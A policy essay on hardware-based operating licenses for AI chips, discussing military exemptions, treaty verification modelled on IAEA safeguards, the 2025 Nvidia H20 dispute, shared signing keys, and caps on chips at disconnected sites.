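A chipmaker could supply the military with chips that have no lock. In Petrie's 2024 design the lock is part of the firmware, so the military could buy ordinary chips with different firmware. But that firmware would carry the chipmaker's signature, so if a copy leaked, other owners could use it to unlock their own chips. To prevent this, the chipmaker would have to tie each copy to particular device IDs. In the 2025 design the checking circuits are part of the silicon, so the chipmaker would have to produce a separate version of the chip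 for a small group of buyers.

A chip with the lock could receive a permanent license. A chip running continuously for five years uses about 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> cycles, which one license could in principle cover. But in the 2024 design a chip loses the rest of its license when it restarts, so it would need a license it could load repeatedly. Chips with random-nonce blocks would need an extra unlocking circuit in every block, and attackers would look for ways to trigger it.

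A government could also sign the licenses for its own chips. This would give it more independence than a delegated key, because no outside authority would set a quota or decide on renewal. Petrie's 2025 design hardwires the public key so that nobody can change it after manufacture. The government would therefore have to give the chipmaker its key before production.

A law could require locks only on exported chips, much as the Chip Security Act would apply only to chips abroad. This would exempt domestic military sites, but also every domestic commercial data center.

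| Arrangement | Who can stop the chips | Who knows how many there are | What happens if a chip leaves the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | Only whoever physically controls them | The chipmaker knows how many it sold; after that, only the owner | It works for anyone |
| Permanent license | Only whoever physically controls them | The authority knows how many it licensed, but not where they are now | It still works, but anyone who finds it can check its ID against the authority's list |
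| Government signs for its own chips | The office that holds the signing key | That office | It stops when its allowance runs out, unless somebody keeps supplying licenses |
| Locks on exports only | For chips at home, only whoever physically controls them | The chipmaker, from its sales records | It works even if smugglers take it abroad |

A permanent license gives the authority little more control over a chip than it would have with no lock. Its main benefit is a list of the exempt chips, which could help investigators trace a stolen one. If the government instead signs its own licenses, stolen chips are much less useful, and no outsider can shut down the site.

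### The case for an exemption

Even a reliable delivery system would probably fail at some sites. Suppose each monthly delivery has a 1 percent chance of arriving too late to keep the chips running. Over five years, or 60 deliveries, a site would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one shutdown. If the chance of a late delivery were one in a thousand, the chance of a shutdown would still be about 6 percent. Failures would also be more likely in a war, when roads close, couriers have other work, and the military most needs its chips.

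The harm from a shutdown depends on what the chips are doing. If the El Capitan supercomputer stopped for a week, weapons scientists would get their simulations a week late. Stopping a system that searches satellite images for signs of an attack would be more serious, because a warning delayed by a week could come too late.

Even if licenses always arrived on time, a regulator that could stop an intelligence agency's chips would have power over decisions that normally belong to elected leaders and military commanders. The regulator might never use that power deliberately, but an official could remove the wrong device IDs from a list, or a court could order the regulator to suspend renewals during a lawsuit. An outside body could also influence a military operation just by threatening a shutdown.

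The licensing channel would also be an attractive target. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and an enemy might find a few key-storage sites easier to attack than dozens of protected data centers. Backups reduce this danger, but each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

Nvidia has made a similar argument about all its customers. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* describes built-in controls as single points of failure and a gift to hackers, and cites the Clipper chip, which was meant to give the US government a way to read encrypted messages. The comparison to the Clipper chip is only partly fair, because an operating license gives nobody access to the owner's data. But the objection to a single point of failure applies directly to a license authority with one signing key.

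### The case against an exemption

Once most chips had locks, the exempt ones would be much more valuable to thieves. Someone who stole 1,000 locked chips just after they had loaded 45-day licenses would get at most 45,000 chip-days of computing. 1,000 unlocked chips with four years of life left could provide about 1.46 million chip-days, more than 30 times as much, so a smuggler could afford much larger bribes to get exempt chips.

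Chips can also leave government sites legally. In 2024 the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired climate research supercomputer with 8,064 processors, for about $480,000. Cheyenne was not used for secret work, and its processors were not AI chips. Agencies handle classified machines more strictly, but mainly to protect the data. An exemption would also need rules for the processors after a machine is retired.

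The "classified" category can also be stretched to cover commercial work. The same companies now sell AI services to the military and the public, and cloud providers are building classified regions for private contractors. A developer with a small defense contract might ask for its whole cluster to be exempt, or alternate between classified work and commercial training on the same cluster. Because nobody publishes the total amount of classified compute, outsiders might not notice if the exempt share doubled.

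Exemptions would be hardest to defend under a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and chip clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier for the example site, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while the site's 10,000 chips would take less than three days.

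Exempting even one secret site of that size could therefore defeat the agreement. Scher and colleagues assume that each side will want assurance that the other has no secret project, and a classified military cluster is an obvious place to put one. A rival might worry more about one such cluster than about a hundred commercial data centers that it could inspect.

### Keeping the lock under national control

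Letting the government issue licenses for its own chips would address much of the case for an exemption. The government could protect its signing keys as it protects its encryption keys, and nobody outside it could refuse a renewal. For a site that must never stop, it could store several months of licenses there or install a server that issues them. Stolen chips would still stop working eventually, which they wouldn't do without a lock.

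The office that signs the licenses should be separate from the agency that runs the chips. Otherwise, an official who helped steal a few hundred chips might also be able to license them. A separate office could notice if it was still licensing chips that the operator had reported as broken. The office would become a target for spies and saboteurs, so the government would need backups.

Self-licensing does little to reassure a rival, because a government that wanted to break a treaty could license its own chips to do so. The rival would need a count of the chips and some evidence of how they were being used.

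Some arms-control treaties require militaries to open their sites to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at military sites, subject to managed access. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, including at missile, submarine and bomber bases. But inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

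New START let inspectors count the other side's weapons but not disable them. Under a similar chip treaty, each government could sign the licenses for its own chips while foreign inspectors count them. A military would accept this more easily than a system that lets outsiders disable its chips. But counting reveals less about chips than about missiles, because chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work without being moved.

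In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that future treaties may have to cover secret military and intelligence uses. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain much more limited, even after that effort.

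These findings suggest a narrower exemption. A drone or missile with a few chips could be exempt, because it can't wait for a license and its chips could contribute little to a large training run. A data center with thousands of chips would still need a license, even if it served the same military command. The rules would also have to stop a government from collecting thousands of chips exempted for use in weapons in one building.

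### What nuclear safeguards and the EU AI Act exempt

Nuclear safeguards have a detailed procedure for military exemptions. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972) is the model for safeguards agreements with countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The safeguards cover nuclear material in all peaceful activities. The treaty forbids these countries from making nuclear explosives but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as submarine reactors.

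Paragraph 14 lets a country withdraw material from safeguards for such a purpose on these terms:

- The country tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that the material is not subject to a separate promise of peaceful use, and that nobody will use it for nuclear weapons or other explosives while it is outside safeguards.
- The country and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards won't apply.
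- The country keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
- Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.
- The IAEA has to agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

No country had used this procedure by 2025. Canada came closest in the late 1980s but abandoned its plan for nuclear submarines. Two countries have since opened talks on submarine fuel. One of them, Brazil, began its talks in 2022. It is designing its own reactor and has the technology to enrich the fuel. A separate agreement with Argentina and the IAEA covers Brazil and provides for "special procedures" for submarine fuel.

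Australia began talks in 2023, after agreeing to acquire nuclear submarines with help from the United States and Britain. Its safeguards agreement contains the terms of paragraph 14. The reactors will arrive as sealed units containing highly enriched uranium, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the submarines. China has still objected repeatedly at the IAEA, arguing that the transfer would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both sets of talks were still going on in 2025.

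Paragraph 14 could be adapted for chips. A government would tell the authority how many chips it was withdrawing, of what type and for how long, but not what they were for. It would also report any exports of these chips and put the chips back under normal licensing when they returned to civilian work.

A promise about how chips will be used would be much harder to check than a promise about submarine fuel. Enriched uranium in a sealed reactor has to stay there to power the submarine, and inspectors can account for it when it comes out. A chip could train a forbidden model for six months and look exactly the same afterward. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement also applies only to countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states have never had to put their military programs under IAEA safeguards. An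 AI treaty between the United States and China would probably have to cover both countries' military programs to be worth signing.

The EU's AI Act has a simpler and broader exclusion for AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whoever carries out the work, including private contractors. The exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers an AI system used only for defense on an ordinary office computer, but doesn't automatically cover every AI system on a military base.

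According to its preamble, the act covers any use of a military system for civilian work or policing, even temporary use. It also covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes. These rules would be useful for a cluster that alternated between classified and commercial jobs.

The act doesn't require anyone to register an excluded system, report how many exist or agree on terms beforehand, so regulators may not know that a system exists, let alone that its purpose has changed. The act regulates AI systems and models, not the chips they run on, so its exclusion is useful only as an example of legal drafting. Paragraph 14 is a better model for a licensing scheme because it combines an exemption with a count.

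### Foreign buyers and the H20 dispute

Exempting a government's own sites doesn't help foreign governments that buy chips from its companies. China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 in 2025 shows how strongly a foreign buyer may object to chips that might contain an off switch.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, giving it less computing power than its best chips to comply with US export rules. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Fortune (2025) reported that officials also demanded supporting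 documents.

The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a remote switch. Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

After Nvidia's denial, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on August 12 that Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so the guidance doesn't prove that it believed the allegation. But the guidance came in response to a tracking bill that would not have let anyone turn off a chip. An operating license would give a suspicious buyer much stronger grounds to object.

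Nvidia objects partly to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. An operating license would be public, and nobody could use it to send a shutdown signal. But the parking-brake comparison still applies, because someone other than the owner would decide whether the chip could keep running.

Nvidia has since moved closer to the US government's position on tracking chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the Fleet Intelligence requirement, announced on November 30, as part of a shift away from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Nvidia does not appear to have changed its position on kill switches.

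The Chinese market may soon matter less to this dispute. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which is also likely to be added to the defense bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China. A future licensing rule would then most affect American allies and countries that buy from both sides.

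#### Why a foreign ministry would refuse

If the United States held the only signing key, a foreign ministry would have to trust every American administration for as long as the chips lasted. A chip bought in 2027 could still be running in 2032. In a trade dispute, the United States could delay a renewal without admitting it was deliberate. If licenses lasted 45 days, the buyer would have at most that long to settle the dispute before its chips stopped, which is far too little time to replace 10,000 of them.

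Governments have paid a great deal to avoid similar dependence. The European Union built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the American military controls GPS. But many countries fly the American F-35 fighter while relying on the United States for parts and software. When some buyers began to worry about this in March 2025, the F-35 program office said publicly that the aircraft had no kill switch. A ministry may accept dependence if it needs the product badly enough, but it will probably also look for alternatives.

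Chinese chips are the obvious alternative to licensed AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the concern that tracking requirements could make competitors such as Huawei more attractive, but says their chips are far behind in quality and scale. An operating license would give buyers a stronger reason to switch than tracking does. Countries without access to good Chinese chips might have to accept licensing anyway, but probably not for their most secret work.

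#### Shared signing keys

A foreign buyer might accept chips that need a license to run if the US government could not shut them down on its own. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each license to protect against key theft, and the same arrangement could also divide political control over the chips.

If *k* of *n* signers must approve a license, any *k* can keep the chips running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop the chips by refusing to sign. The table compares the main choices for chips that an American company sells to a foreign government.

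| Signatures needed | Who can keep the chips running | Who can stop them | Keys a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's | Washington | Washington | 1 |
| Either Washington's or the buyer's | Either government | Both, if neither will sign | 1 |
| Both governments' | Both together | Either government | 2 |
| Two of three: Washington, the buyer and a neutral body | Any two | Any two | 2 |

If either government can sign a license alone, the buyer is safe from a cutoff, but Washington can't enforce anything against the buyer. Requiring both signatures restores Washington's ability to stop the chips by refusing to sign. It also lets the buyer stop its own chips if somebody steals them, even if Washington would have kept licensing them.

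The two-of-three arrangement is probably the most promising for a treaty. The buyer and the neutral body could renew the licenses over Washington's objection, while Washington and the neutral body could stop a buyer that broke the agreement. The outcome of most disputes would then depend on who controlled the neutral body. A buyer that expected it to side with Washington would see little difference between this arrangement and a switch controlled by the United States.

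The two-of-three scheme also tolerates failures better. If each signing office is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, a scheme that needs both governments can't sign about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.03 percent for the two-of-three scheme. The courier's work stays the same, because the signers finish before the disc leaves for the site. A threshold signature combines the parties' contributions into one ordinary signature, so the license file doesn't get larger.

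Shared keys don't rule out a hidden second key in the chip. A buyer could take sample chips apart to check, but that takes rare skills and might miss a well-hidden flaw. In the 2024 design, a firmware update could also replace the shared public key with the US government's own. The buyer would therefore need a share in approving updates, or at least time to examine them before installation.

### Who qualifies for the looser terms

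A disconnected site needs longer licenses than a connected one, so an operator might disconnect its site just to get them. A rule that granted 45-day licenses to any site without an internet connection would reward this. The operator could collect the licenses, reconnect the next day and keep computing until they expired, even if the authority decided to stop it.

#### Registration

The authority should grant the longer license terms to specific chips rather than to a building. The operator would submit the chips' device IDs before disconnecting, and the authority would sign longer licenses only for those chips. If the operator then moved another 1,000 chips into the building, the added chips would still have short licenses.

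*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agreement that would begin with unique IDs and a registry for the most advanced chips, then add a record of each change of owner and random audits. Only countries with certified AI regulation could import the chips. A license authority could use the registry to check that an operator had bought the chips on its list and that nobody else had already registered them.

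Governments may refuse to list secret sites in an international registry. A cleared national office could hold the detailed list and give the authority only the total number of chips and a cryptographic hash of the list. The hash would let inspectors detect later changes, but they couldn't tell whether the original list was accurate without checking some of the chips.

#### A cap on chips

The authority could link the number of chips to the length of their licenses. Suppose it wants to prevent a disconnected operator from carrying out more than *C* operations after a decision to stop. If each chip performs *r* useful operations a second and a license lasts *V* seconds, the largest safe number of chips is

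*N* = *C* / (*rV*).

The table sets *C* at the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and *r* at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and assumes that the site has no other licenses stored.

| License validity period | Largest number of chips |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 289,000 |
| 22 days | 13,200 |
| 45 days | 6,400 |
| 105 days | 2,800 |
| 380 days | 760 |

The example site's 10,000 chips would be too many for 45-day licenses. The operator could divide them between two sites, but only if the sites had no fast link. If both sites were on the same closed network, the cap would have to cover them together, because their chips could be used in the same training run. The authority would also have to lower the cap as chips got faster.

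These limits still leave a gap, because a training run might already be half finished when the authority decided to stop it. A cap based on half the threshold would allow for this, but it would also halve every number in the table. If a government licensed its own chips, others would have only its promise to keep to the cap unless someone outside the government could count the chips.

#### Proof of need

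The operator should have to show why it can't use shorter licenses. A classified site could provide a statement from the government office that approves its security. For a private company, an independent auditor could examine whether a one-way link or a narrow connection would be enough. A company that isolates its cluster to protect model weights might accept daily licenses through a data diode, and would then not need the 45-day terms.

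The approval should expire, perhaps every year, because needs change. It should also cover only the chips that do the protected work, so that a small defense contract doesn't loosen the rules for the whole company. If a contractor used 500 of its 5,000 chips for a classified project, the other 4,500 could stay on daily licenses in a connected part of the data center.

The penalty for a false application should outweigh what the operator could gain from it. The authority could refuse that operator longer license terms for several years and require more inspections. It could also charge disconnected operators for courier visits and audits, so that disconnecting would bring extra work and expense along with the longer licenses.

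#### Chips that move

Under Paragraph 14, safeguards resume when nuclear material returns to peaceful use, and a chip should likewise return to normal licensing when it leaves an eligible site. The operator would have to report the move, and the authority would remove the chip from the site's list. But the chip could still have weeks of allowance left, and its owner might have kept copies of unused licenses.

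The 2024 design makes it possible to cancel both. Suppose the highest license issued for the chip was number 80. An inspector could restart the chip, which erases its allowance, and then watch staff load a one-day license numbered 81. The chip would then reject every older license. The authority could confirm the change from an attestation of the last license number, without recovering any discs.

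Other arrangements make the return harder. Chips with purely date-based licenses don't track license numbers, so the old license would work until it expired. A permanent license would have to include some way to cancel it. Self-licensed chips with a hardwired government key would accept licenses from the civilian authority only if the chipmaker had built in both public keys. Otherwise, the government would have to either keep licensing those chips after it sold them or destroy them when it no longer needed them.
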